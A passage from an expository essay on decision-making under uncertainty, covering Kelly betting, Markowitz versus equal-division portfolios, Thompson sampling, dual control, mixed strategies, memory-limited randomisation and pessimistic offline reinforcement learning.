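Errors matter even more to an agent that sizes its bets by its estimates. A gambler who thinks the wire is right 70% of the time will bet 40% of his wealth on each game, because Kelly's fraction at even money is 0.7 − 0.3. If the wire is really right 60% of the time, he is betting twice the best amount. The table shows what happens over 100 games if he wins exactly 60.

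| Fraction bet each time | Final wealth, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% (half the best fraction) | 4.5 |
| 20% (the best fraction) | 7.5 |
| 40% (twice the best fraction) | 0.78 |

The overconfident gambler loses money although he has a real advantage over the bookmaker. He bets twice the right share, which eliminates his growth, whereas betting half the right share would only reduce it. Many gamblers therefore bet only part of what the formula recommends, often half. For this gambler, half would be 20%, which happens to be the right share.

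An agent that has already corrected its credences doesn't need this discount. If the gambler thinks it equally likely that the wire is right 70% or 50% of the time, his credence in the next message is 60%, and he should bet the full 20%. Betting half of Kelly's fraction can be a rough correction for credences that the gambler suspects are too confident. It can also suit a gambler who dislikes risk more than logarithmic utility implies. With *g* = 2 and a wire he knows is right 60% of the time, he should bet about 10%, or about half of Kelly's fraction.

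### Markowitz portfolios and the test of equal division

Stock markets provide a large body of evidence on what estimation errors do to carefully chosen shares. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets when an investor cares only about the average and the variance of the return. Let *μ* be the list of expected returns above the interest on a safe asset, and Σ the table of variances and covariances, which records how much each asset varies and how far the assets move together. The investor chooses amounts *x* to maximise

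*x*ᵀ*μ* − (*γ*/2) *x*ᵀΣ*x*, which gives *x* = (1/*γ*) Σ⁻¹*μ*,

where *γ* measures dislike of risk. If the assets are uncorrelated, the amount in each is proportional to its expected return divided by its variance. Nothing in the formula sets a share equal to the probability that an asset will do best.

The formula is extremely sensitive to errors when assets move together. *1/N* (2006), a draft by Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal, gives the example of two assets that both have an expected return of 8% and a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half in each. If the investor wrongly estimates the first return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of her money in the first asset, funded by selling borrowed units of the second worth 535% of her money. With uncorrelated assets, the same mistake would shift the division only to 53:47. When the correlation is high, the small error looks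 like an almost riskless opportunity, because one asset seems to offer a higher return for nearly the same risk.

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 ways of choosing a portfolio with equal division, which puts 1/*N* of the money into each of *N* assets. For each month in seven sets of market data, they estimated each method's inputs from the preceding months, usually 120, and recorded the resulting portfolio's return in that month. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. The table gives monthly figures for Markowitz's formula from the paper's 2006 draft, first with estimates from the whole period, including months the investor could not yet have seen, and then with past data only.

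| Assets | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz with past data | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| National stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

Optimising with hindsight would have done much better than dividing equally, but optimising from past data did worse in every dataset. None of the 14 methods consistently beat equal division, although several were designed specifically to reduce estimation error. One standard Bayesian method pulled the estimated returns towards a common value, as Smith and Winkler's correction does, but it still relied too heavily on the original estimates. Methods that ignored expected returns and were designed only to reduce risk, without selling borrowed assets, did better.

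DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data an investor would need. In the simplest case, where she knows the variances and covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, optimising is better on average when

*S*² − *E*² > *N*/*M*.

Here *S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, *E* that of equal division, and *M* the number of months of data. If *S* = 0.20 and *E* = 0.15, an investor with 5 assets needs about 24 years of data, and one with 25 assets needs about 119. If she must also estimate the variances and covariances, she needs more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50, based on figures from the US stock market. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised the 6,000-month figure as a 500-year wait. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, argues that the research behind this claim is messier. The figure applies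 to 50 assets and to Markowitz's formula without any correction for error, so it doesn't show that all optimising is hopeless.

Later researchers have looked for methods that do better than equal division. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) argues for a compromise between equal division and full optimisation, using simple rules that consider each asset's volatility but ignore the correlations between assets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original test with data up to 2023, which include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again, no method beat equal division on every dataset, but more methods beat it on at least one. In their main test, the rival methods had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio, at the 10% level, in 22 of 78 comparisons. Fourteen of those 22 came from two overlapping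 collections of US stocks. In one of these collections, Markowitz's plain formula had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for equal division, but on US industries it had 0.06 against 0.22.

These tests give good reason to distrust precise shares calculated from noisy estimates, but they don't support equal division as a general answer to doubt. DeMiguel and colleagues used it as a benchmark, not a recommendation. Their results also favour optimising when there are few assets, plenty of data and a large potential gain. And every investor in these tests dislikes variance, which is a reason to spread money even if their estimates were exact. A donor who wants to do the most good on average has no such reason when returns are constant, however noisy her estimates are.

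### Equal division under an untrusted model

An investor who guards against the worst case has a stronger reason to divide equally. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, proved that her best portfolio approaches equal division as her trust in her model of returns declines. She starts from her best model, considers every other model within a distance *κ* of it, and chooses the portfolio whose risk is smallest under the worst of them. For a broad class of risk measures, the worst-case risk of a portfolio with weights *w* is

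(risk under her own model) + *Cκ*‖*w*‖,

where *C* is a constant and ‖*w*‖, the norm, measures the size of the list of weights. One such norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Among weights that add up to 1, equal weights have the smallest norm, so they win once *κ* is large enough for the second term to dominate.

Suppose an investor expects 9% from one fund and 8% from another, and cares only about her expected return in the worst case. She puts shares *w*₁ and *w*₂ of her money in the two funds. An imaginary opponent can lower the two returns, as long as the square root of the sum of the squared reductions is no more than *κ*. The opponent does the most damage by reducing each fund's return in proportion to its share, so the worst-case return is 9*w*₁ + 8*w*₂ − *κ*√(*w*₁² + *w*₂²). The best share for the first fund depends on *κ* as follows.

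| *κ*, in percentage points | Best share in the first fund |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 54% |

The share falls smoothly from all to half. Only one value of *κ* would make it equal the investor's credence that the first fund is better, and the match would be accidental. More distrust pushes the share below that credence. Pflug and colleagues ran a test with 151 weeks of returns on seven market indexes, in which the investor minimised the average of her worst losses. They found that equal division became exactly optimal at about a third of the distance their general proof required.

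The theorem needs several conditions, and Pflug and colleagues say they are not recommending equal division in general. The result depends on how the investor measures the distance between models, and the proof does not carry over to the Kullback–Leibler distance, another common measure. The investor must also be about equally unsure of all the assets. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, note that investors can often estimate very accurately how each asset behaves on its own. If an investor is unsure only about how the assets move together, the worst case is that they all rise and fall at once. Spreading her money then gives no protection against a large loss, and if she measures risk by the standard deviation, she may do best with a single asset.

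The result also requires the investor to invest all her money. Carassus and Wiesel (2025), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximisation*, extend it to investors who maximise expected utility under the worst model, and find that as distrust grows the best strategy approaches the one with the smallest norm. If the investor can keep her money in a safe account, that strategy is to invest nothing. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, which applies the theorem to charity, treats keeping the money as one more option with an uncertain value, so it gets only an equal share. That is right only if the donor is as unsure about the effects of keeping her money as about the effects of giving it away.

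Markowitz said he split his retirement contributions equally between bonds and shares to "minimize my future regret". The halves were equal because he treated bonds and shares as the two options, and the split could have changed if he had counted individual funds. Jane has the same problem if she finds two deworming charities and one soup kitchen. If she splits her budget equally, deworming gets two-thirds when she counts charities and half when she counts causes, though her credence in the theory that favours it is 60% either way.

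## Whether repetition, learning or an opponent justifies randomising

Repetition alone does not justify randomising. An agent that cannot split a single choice can still split a long series, following a view in about 40% of its choices if it has 40% credence in that view. But in the guessing game with red and green lights, always guessing red does best over 10,000 trials, just as it does over one. The observer in that game sees the colour whatever she guesses, nobody picks the lights to defeat her, and she can remember any plan she makes. The case for randomising is stronger when one of these conditions fails.

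### Acting on one draw from the posterior

Suppose a doctor knows that treatment A works for 55% of patients. Treatment B is new, and she thinks every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. B's expected success rate is 50%, so under argmax she gives everyone A and never finds out whether B is better.

Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, avoids this trap. Before each patient, she randomly draws a possible success rate for B from her posterior, which is her credences given the results so far. She gives B if that rate is above 55% and A otherwise, then updates her credences on the result. Her chance of choosing B therefore equals her credence that B is the better treatment, so she hedges exactly in proportion to her doubt.

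After *k* successes and *n* failures, the posterior density of B's success rate *x* is proportional to *xᵏ*(1 − *x*)*ⁿ*. The first few rounds might go as follows.

| Patient | B's record so far | Chance of choosing B | Choice and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 45% | B, works |
| 2 | 1 success | 70% | B, fails |
| 3 | 1 success, 1 failure | 43% | A, works |
| 4 | 1 success, 1 failure | 43% | B, works |
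| 5 | 2 successes, 1 failure | 61% | |

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how the method directs experiments to the actions worth testing. In one example, the first action has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third 2 times in 5. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It stops testing the second action because that action is almost certainly worse than the first. An agent that explored by choosing actions at random in some rounds would test the second as often as the third.

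*MINTS* (2026) proves the usual kind of guarantee, a limit on the agent's total regret, for a variant of Thompson sampling. Over *T* rounds, the regret from an option that is worse than the best one by Δ per round grows at most in proportion to log(*T*Δ²)/Δ, whereas an agent that never learns can lose an amount proportional to *T*.

Another guarantee limits mistakes, meaning rounds in which the agent doesn't choose the best option. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, prove that Thompson sampling makes, on average, at most twice as many mistakes as any other policy. The proof, which an early version of GPT-5.6 found, assumes that results from one option reveal nothing about the others, and that an option changes only when the agent chooses it.

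In a single round, Thompson sampling amounts to probability matching, as in the guessing game. If an agent has credence *q* in the more likely of two options, argmax is wrong with probability 1 − *q* and Thompson sampling with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Thompson sampling is therefore wrong 2*q* times as often as argmax, a factor that approaches two as the agent becomes more certain.

### A plan can explore without dice

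If the doctor has only one patient left, she should choose A. If she has two, she does slightly better by trying B first and repeating it only if it works. That plan gives 1.108 expected successes, compared with 1.100 for giving both patients A and 1.074 for Thompson sampling. Over a very long series of patients, always choosing A would succeed 55% of the time, while Thompson sampling would approach an expected 65%. Most of the benefit comes from trying B, which she can schedule without a random draw.

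Icard gives the example of a diner deciding whether to order a familiar dish or try a new one. If the diner could foresee every sequence of orders and results, with their probabilities, some fixed plan would have the highest expected value. When the options are independent and change only when chosen, and later rewards are discounted at a constant rate, the best plan is to choose the option with the highest Gittins index at each step. This index is a score that reflects both an option's expected reward and the value of what the agent could learn from it.

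In most other problems, the best plan is too hard to compute. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Thompson sampling as a common approximation to it, but other approximations use no randomness. Under the upper-confidence rule, an agent adds a bonus to each option's estimate, larger for options it has tried less, and chooses the option with the highest total. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) gives a regret bound for this rule of about 8 ln *T*/Δ for each inferior option, plus a constant, and notes that a similar bound holds for Thompson sampling. If one option is worse by Δ = 0.2 per round, the main term is 368 after *T* = 10,000 rounds, while choosing that option every time would give a regret of 2,000.

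Thompson sampling's random draw can be a drawback for an agent that worries about bad luck. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, study the search for the highest point of an unknown function. They prove that, with a small probability δ, the regret of Thompson sampling can reach a level that grows as a power of 1/δ. Researchers had already established high-probability bounds for the upper-confidence rule. Thompson sampling is a convenient way to explore, but its success doesn't show that an agent needs randomness to learn.

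### Caution that stops an agent learning

Brainard's policymaker takes a smaller step when she is unsure how strongly her action works. That is right for a single decision, but she also learns little from a small step. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) shows how this can prevent learning altogether.

Suppose she wants to move an outcome by 1. Her credences about the effect per unit of action have mean 1 and variance 9, so the cautious formula gives an action of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Random shocks with a variance of 1 also affect the outcome. If her credences and the shocks follow bell curves, then observing the result of an action *u* changes the variance of her credences from *s*² to

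*s*²/(1 + *s*²*u*²).

An action of 0.1 reduces the variance only from 9 to 8.3, while an action of 1 would reduce it to 0.9. If the effect also drifts, adding 1 to the variance each period, the policymaker ends up less certain than when she started, so she acts even less next time. As long as her average estimate stays at 1, her uncertainty keeps growing and her action keeps shrinking.

Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). In the lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2026), Ritschel concludes that the cautious controller suits systems whose properties are nearly constant, but not systems whose properties change over time.

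The remedy is to count the information an action produces as part of its value, an approach engineers call dual control. If the policymaker will face the same task once more, and the effect of her action doesn't change, the first action that minimises her total expected loss is about 0.15 instead of 0.1. She accepts a slightly worse expected result now so that she can act on a better estimate later. In the last period she no longer needs information, so the cautious formula is right again.

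Engineers can rarely calculate dual control exactly, so they use simpler methods. Ritschel lists a minimum size for the action, a penalty for remaining uncertainty, and an extra test signal, which can be pseudo-random or designed in advance. The signal has to disturb the system enough to reveal how it works, but it doesn't have to be random.

In some systems even deliberate testing is a mistake. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, considers a system whose state *x* changes according to

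next *x* = *ax* + *u* + *w*.

The controller chooses *u*, an opponent chooses a disturbance *w* between −1 and 1, and the fixed number *a* could be anything from −Δ to Δ. The aim is to keep the maximum size of *x* as small as possible. The best controller keeps track of which values of *a* still fit the data and acts as if the middle one were true. It guarantees that the size of *x* never exceeds 1 + Δ, which is 4 if Δ = 3. It learns only from the disturbances and never runs a test, because the unknown *a* could amplify the test's effect before the controller could use what it learned. Ho compares only controllers that don't randomise, so the result doesn't show whether one that does could do better.

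### An opponent who can anticipate the agent

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each put down a coin. Ann wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose Bob can work out how Ann chooses but can't predict the result of a coin toss. She then loses if she makes any fixed choice, but tossing a fair coin guarantees her an average of 0, whatever he does.

Ann gains no particular advantage by randomising in proportion to her credences. Suppose she has 0.6 credence that Bob will play heads. If that credence is accurate, her expected value is 0.2 if she always plays heads, but only 0.04 if she plays heads 60% of the time. If Bob knows her odds, playing heads 60% of the time loses her 0.2 on average, while tossing a fair coin loses her nothing on average. Her safest odds depend on the payoffs. If she won 3 for two heads, won 1 for two tails and lost 1 otherwise, her safest odds would be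 to play heads a third of the time, which would guarantee her an average of 1/3.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, argues that Ann is protected by Bob's uncertainty about her choice, not by her own. He illustrates this with a simplified poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player puts in $1. One player has a hidden card, equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and may bet another $2. Suppose the opponent's card is face up and shows 0.5. The first player should always bet with a higher card, and bluff with half of the lower ones. He could toss a coin to decide when to bluff, or he could bluff whenever his card is below 0.25. The opponent can't see the card, so the bluffs are equally hard to predict either way.

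An agent without precise credences may want to randomise even when it has no opponent. Zollman's example is a traveller who knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%. A short connection is worth 1 if her first flight is on time and 0 if it is late. Suppose a long connection is worth 0.2 and 0.8 in the same two cases. The lowest expected value within her range is 0.30 for the short connection, 0.32 for the long one and 0.46 for a fair coin toss between them. If she wants to maximise this lowest value, she should toss the coin. But if the coin then picks the short connection, she will wish she had booked the long one or could toss again. Zollman thinks any theory on which an agent prefers a lottery to its possible results faces this difficulty. The difficulty counts against randomising as a general answer to vague credences, though it matters less to Ann, who can't toss again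 without Bob anticipating that too.

### Following experts in a hostile world

The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, extends protection of this kind to a long series of choices. In each round an agent follows one of *N* experts, and each expert suffers a loss between 0 and 1. An opponent may choose the losses. All the experts start with a weight of 1, and the agent follows each with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After every round, the agent updates the weights:

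new weight = old weight × *e*^(−*η* × loss),

where *η* sets how fast it reacts. Suppose there are two experts and *η* = 0.5. If the first loses 1 and the second loses nothing, the first expert's weight falls to 0.61, and the agent follows it with probability 38% in the next round. After a second such loss, the probability is 27%.

The agent's expected total loss over *T* rounds exceeds that of the best single expert by at most

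ln *N*/*η* + *ηT*/8.

The bound is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), where it equals √((*T*/2) ln *N*). With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, *η* is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round.

No fixed rule for picking one expert can guarantee anything close to this. In each round, an opponent who knows the rule can assign a loss of 1 to the expert the agent is about to follow and 0 to the rest. After 10,000 rounds, the agent has lost 10,000. The ten experts' losses also total 10,000, so the best expert has lost at most 1,000 and the agent's regret is at least 9,000. Randomising helps here, provided that the opponent sets each round's losses before seeing the draw.

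An agent that can divide its stake in each round does not need to choose at random. In Freund and Schapire's version of the problem, the agent divides a resource among the experts in proportion to their weights. Its loss is then certain to equal the weighted average of the experts' losses, and the same bound holds.

The weights Hedge gives to experts equal the agent's credences only in a special case. Suppose each expert gives a probability for each possible result, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. With *η* = 1, the update is then Bayes' rule, and each expert's share of the weight is the agent's posterior credence in it. For other losses, the best *η* depends on the number of rounds, so two agents with the same evidence may rightly use different weights.

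An indifferent environment can also contain patterns that happen to defeat a fixed method. *The Power of Noise* gives the example of sorting programs that use random choices to reduce the effect of unexpected structure in their data. An agent that knew how likely each pattern was could choose a fixed method that did at least as well on average as randomising, but agents often don't know this.

### Searching without remembering

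Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tried to explain the success of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for varying its actions as well as for its results. They looked for problems in which random behaviour is optimal, and one they found was the search for a hidden reward.

Suppose a cookie is in one of two jars. The agent has 0.8 credence that it is in the left jar and 0.2 that it is in the right. It looks in one jar at a time until it finds the cookie, but can't remember where it has looked, so it uses the same odds each time. If it looks in jar *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and the cookie is there, it needs 1/*qᵢ* tries on average. Weighting by the credences *pᵢ* gives an expected number of tries of

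Σᵢ *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*.

Raising *qᵢ* reduces this sum at a rate of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*². When the sum is as small as possible, this rate is the same for every jar, since otherwise the agent could reduce the sum further by shifting probability from one jar to another. So *qᵢ* is proportional to √*pᵢ*. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the agent should look in the left jar two-thirds of the time.

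| Rule | Chance of looking left | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100% | Infinite, since 20% of searches never end |
| Match the credences | 80% | 2 |
| Equal odds | 50% | 2 |
| Square root of credence | 67% | 1.8 |
| Left first, then right | Fixed order | 1.2 |

Matching the credences does no better than ignoring them, since with *n* jars both rules need *n* tries on average. The square-root rule is the case *g* = 2 in the previous section's family of payoffs, because searching a place half as often means taking twice as long to find something there.

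But a fixed order beats all the random rules, and the agent needs only to remember whether it has already looked in the left jar to follow it. This weakens one of Eysenbach and Levine's illustrations, in which a physician tries different treatments on a patient who keeps returning, because a real physician would check which treatments had already failed. The square-root rule is the right one for a searcher with no record of what it has tried.

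They also proved that the training method produces the square-root odds if the reward for each option is half the logarithm of its credence, and that the method is equivalent to playing against an opponent who chooses the reward. These results identify problems that the method solves, but don't show that a program should act randomly whenever it is unsure what people want.

### Randomness in place of memory

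Icard considers limited memory one of only two good reasons to randomise. The other is that an agent may run out of time to think when the best option it has found so far involves a random choice. The memory argument is stronger, because it applies even to an agent that reasons perfectly.

He describes a driver who will pass 35 stop signs. At each one there is a 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping wears out the car at a growing rate, so stopping *K* times costs 1.1*ᴷ*. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3 signs, for an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who can't remember what she did at earlier signs can't carry out that plan. Always stopping would cost her 28.1 and never stopping about 70, but if she skips each sign with probability 0.1, the expected cost is about 27.4. Repetition gives her a reason to stop at some signs and skip others,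 but she has a reason to choose at random only because she can't remember her earlier choices.

In another of Icard's examples, an agent must judge whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. It thinks the two equally likely and can remember only its current guess. The best rule that doesn't randomise is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% ever after. This is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but only 57% after 200, because a tail eventually turns up either way. A better rule gives the agent about a 3% chance of returning to the 99% guess each time it sees a head. After the first few dozen tosses, this rule is always right at least 77% of the time.

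The advantage can be far larger. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any fixed amount of memory, there are problems of this kind in which every non-random rule with that much memory is barely better than guessing, while a random rule with only two memory states is almost always right.

A random rule can be hard to follow, however. Zollman discusses a professor who should turn after the second of two identical barns but can't remember whether she has passed the first. Getting home has a value of 3, turning too early 0 and missing the turn 1. Never turning gives her 1, while turning with probability 1/4 at each barn has an expected value of 9/8. But when she reaches a barn, she calculates a 3/7 chance that it is the second, so turning for certain now appears to be worth 9/7, and following her plan looks wrong to her.

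The randomness must also come from outside the agent's limited memory. A program that generates pseudo-random numbers has to store its place in the sequence, and the driver could use the same storage to count stop signs.

### Whether a community should do better than argmax

Gavin and Jan argue in the Effective Altruism Forum post *We can do better than argmax* (2022) that a charitable community shouldn't put all its people and money into the cause it ranks first. They recommend softmax, a formula that gives a cause with estimated value *v* a share proportional to *e*^(*v*/*τ*). The temperature *τ* starts high and falls as the community learns. If two causes have estimated values of 10 and 9, the first gets 55% when *τ* = 5, 73% when *τ* = 1 and over 99% when *τ* = 0.2.

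Their reasons for diversifying are good. Causes become crowded, people have different talents, nobody has thought of every option, and switching causes whenever two close estimates change places wastes years of work. But none of these reasons leads to the softmax formula. When causes become crowded, the best way to divide resources depends on how fast each cause's returns diminish. The value of exploring a cause depends on how uncertain its estimate is, yet softmax gives two causes with the same estimate the same share, even if one has been studied for decades and the other for a week.

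Gavin and Jan concede that a perfectly coordinated community could get all these benefits by applying argmax to whole portfolios, or to ways of making decisions, instead of to single causes. They defend softmax because people can't do that calculation well and tend to copy a few central estimates. That is a fair criticism of how people use argmax, but a rule of thumb that improves on a bad habit may still be far from the best division among causes.

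Random choice can help a community whose members can't coordinate. Zollman discusses the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. Suppose 100 people want to go and the bar comfortably holds 60. If they all reason alike and make the same choice, the bar is either packed or empty. If each goes with probability 0.6, about 60 turn up, though on nearly half of nights there are more than 60. The 0.6 comes from the size of the bar, not from anyone's credence that it will be a good night. A rota would fill the bar exactly every time, but somebody would have to draw it up and the others would have to accept it. A random rule that is the same for everyone is easier to adopt and seems fairer.

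## Evidence from agents trained on fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as hospital files or logs of a robot's movements, and can't try new actions until someone puts it to use. Engineers choose this kind of training where experiments are expensive or dangerous. Researchers can also use it to test hedging, because the agent has to decide how to treat actions that are missing from its record. They can later measure how well the agent did.

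### Why the agent overrates what it has not seen

Many of these agents learn a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward they expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting well afterwards. Each step in the record consists of a situation, an action, a reward *r* and the next situation *s*′. Training moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *γ* is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. The maximum covers every action *a*′ that is possible in the next situation, including actions that nobody took there. The agent's values for those actions are guesses, and the maximum picks out the guesses that are too high.

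This is the optimiser's curse again, but here the error spreads. If the agent overvalues a situation, it also overrates every action that leads there, then the earlier actions that lead to those, and so on.

An agent that could experiment would try an action it had overrated, receive less reward than it had estimated, and lower its estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that an offline agent never gets that correction, and that training steers it towards the actions with the most inflated values.

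### Subtracting a penalty for doubt

The usual remedy is pessimism. The agent replaces each estimate with

estimate − *λ* × uncertainty,

and then takes the action with the highest result. The uncertainty might be half the width of a confidence interval, or the disagreement between several models trained on the same record. The designer chooses *λ*.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the guarantee with a choice between two slot-machine arms. Suppose arm A has paid out in 600 of 1,000 recorded tries, so its true rate is very probably between 0.57 and 0.63. Arm B has paid out in two of three, so its true rate could be anything from 0.09 to 0.99. An agent that picks the highest observed rate (argmax) chooses B, because 0.67 is more than 0.60. A pessimistic agent compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.57 and 0.09, and chooses A.

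Let *R*(*a*) be an arm's true rate and *L*(*a*) the lower end of its range. If all the ranges are correct and the pessimist picks arm *â*, then for any other arm *b*,

*R*(*â*) ≥ *L*(*â*) ≥ *L*(*b*), so *R*(*b*) − *R*(*â*) ≤ *R*(*b*) − *L*(*b*).

The pessimist therefore does worse than arm *b* by at most the amount it underrated arm *b*. It underrates an arm with a long record only slightly, so it is sure to do almost as well as any such arm, however little it knows about the rest. Argmax has no such protection, because a single badly overrated arm can mislead it.

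A similar result holds for long sequences of actions. For a given policy, let *C* be the largest ratio between how often the policy would reach a situation and take a particular action there, and how often that pair appears in the record. A larger *C* means the record covers the policy more thinly. With *n* recorded steps, and under some technical conditions, a pessimistic agent falls short of the policy by at most a constant times √(*C*/*n*). This holds for every policy the agent could have chosen, so the agent does nearly as well as any good policy that the record covers well. Without pessimism, the bound uses the largest *C* of any available policy. If an agent makes 20 two-way choices and each sequence leads somewhere different, there are more than a million paths, and no record can cover them all well.

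The guarantee gives no useful bound for a policy that relies on an action missing from the record, because *C* is then infinite. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such results, Steier (2025) calls coverage the binding constraint on offline learning. When coverage is poor, Steier advises against deploying the agent without first collecting more data.

### How conservative Q-learning sets the penalty

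Kumar and colleagues built pessimism into training in 2020 with a method called conservative Q-learning. They added this term to the quantity that training minimises:

*α* × (average *Q* of the actions the agent favours − average *Q* of the actions in the record).

Training therefore lowers the values of actions the agent likes and raises the values of actions that people actually took. If the agent stores a separate value for each action, the result is

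*Q* = usual target − *α*(*π*/*β* − 1),

where *π* is the agent's probability of taking the action and *β* is the action's share of the record in that situation. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take either of two actions, which make up 5% and 95% of the record. The rare action loses 9*α* and the common one gains about 0.5*α*, so the agent's average expectation falls by about 4.3*α*.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, if *α* is large enough, the agent very probably will not overestimate its own performance. On many of the test tasks then in use, their agents scored two to five times as high as agents trained by earlier methods.

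The penalty does not measure how likely the estimate is to be wrong. For a given *α*, an action that makes up 5% of 100 recorded steps gets the same penalty as one that makes up 5% of a million, although the agent has far better evidence about the second. The *α* that the proof requires falls as the record grows, but the designer has to make that adjustment.

Later researchers have tried to make such methods less pessimistic. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) calculate values from several recorded steps at a time instead of one, which keeps the values closer to the results of the recorded behaviour. They prove that their agent does at least as well as that behaviour, and it outperformed single-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of simulated control tasks. Such proofs often do not hold for the neural networks used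 in practice. Jiang and Xie note, for example, that a common way of estimating a network's uncertainty from its last layer breaks the theoretical guarantee.

### The worst return and the worst regret

A pessimist can guard against a low return or against a large regret, and the two aims can require different actions. Jiang and Xie show this with two arms whose ranges have the same midpoint. If arm 1's average return is between 0.4 and 0.6 and arm 2's is between 0.2 and 0.8, arm 1 has the better worst return. But the largest regret is 0.4 for both, since arm 1 could fall short by 0.8 − 0.4 and arm 2 by 0.6 − 0.2. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss halves the largest regret to 0.2, but lowers the worst expected return from arm 1's 0.4 to 0.3.

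If arm 2's return could be as high as 0.9, the largest regret from choosing arm 1 would rise to 0.5. An agent that had to pick one arm would then choose arm 1 if it were maximising its worst-case return, but arm 2 if it were minimising its largest regret. If it could randomise to limit its regret, the ends of the ranges would determine the probability of choosing each arm, as they determine the share of Manski's patients who get each treatment.

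Pessimism can also be relative to a reference policy, such as a hospital's current practice. For each policy, the agent finds the plausible world where that policy does worst compared with current practice, then picks the policy with the best worst-case comparison. Current practice scores 0 against itself, so the chosen policy scores at least 0. This means it is no worse than current practice, provided that the true world is among those the agent considers. The approach suits an organisation whose current policy is acceptable, and it gives up less potential gain than choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return.

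### Averaging over the worlds that fit the data

A maximiser would object that the worst plausible world may be very unlikely. A Bayesian agent instead weights each world that fits the dataset by its posterior probability and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average return. If the agent can remember what happens during deployment, that policy may include finding out which world it is in.

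Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't see everything that determines the results of its actions. In the epistemic version, one world is drawn at random from the agent's posterior at the start of each run. That world stays fixed for the whole run, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. A policy's expected return is the same in this imaginary task as in real use, as long as the agent's initial credences were sound.

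An agent may face hidden information even when its sensors show it everything. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It has learned to read every map from its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows.

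They also trained a program to label pictures of clothing, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and another try at the same picture until it was right. The program learned to give one fixed answer for each picture, so when that answer was wrong, it repeated it until time ran out. Suppose the program assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three labels and may make up to 20 guesses. Repeating the likeliest label gives an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 wrong guesses. Trying the labels in order of likelihood gives an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Both policies start with the same guess, and the second does better only because it changes its guess after an error.

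Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be almost certain to be optimal and still do worse on average than acting at random. In their construction, "stay" always pays 0. "Switch" pays 1 in world A and −*c* in world B, and the agent has credence *ε* in world B. Always switching is the best policy with probability 1 − *ε*, but its average payoff per step is

(1 − *ε*) − *εc* = 1 − (*c* + 1)*ε*.

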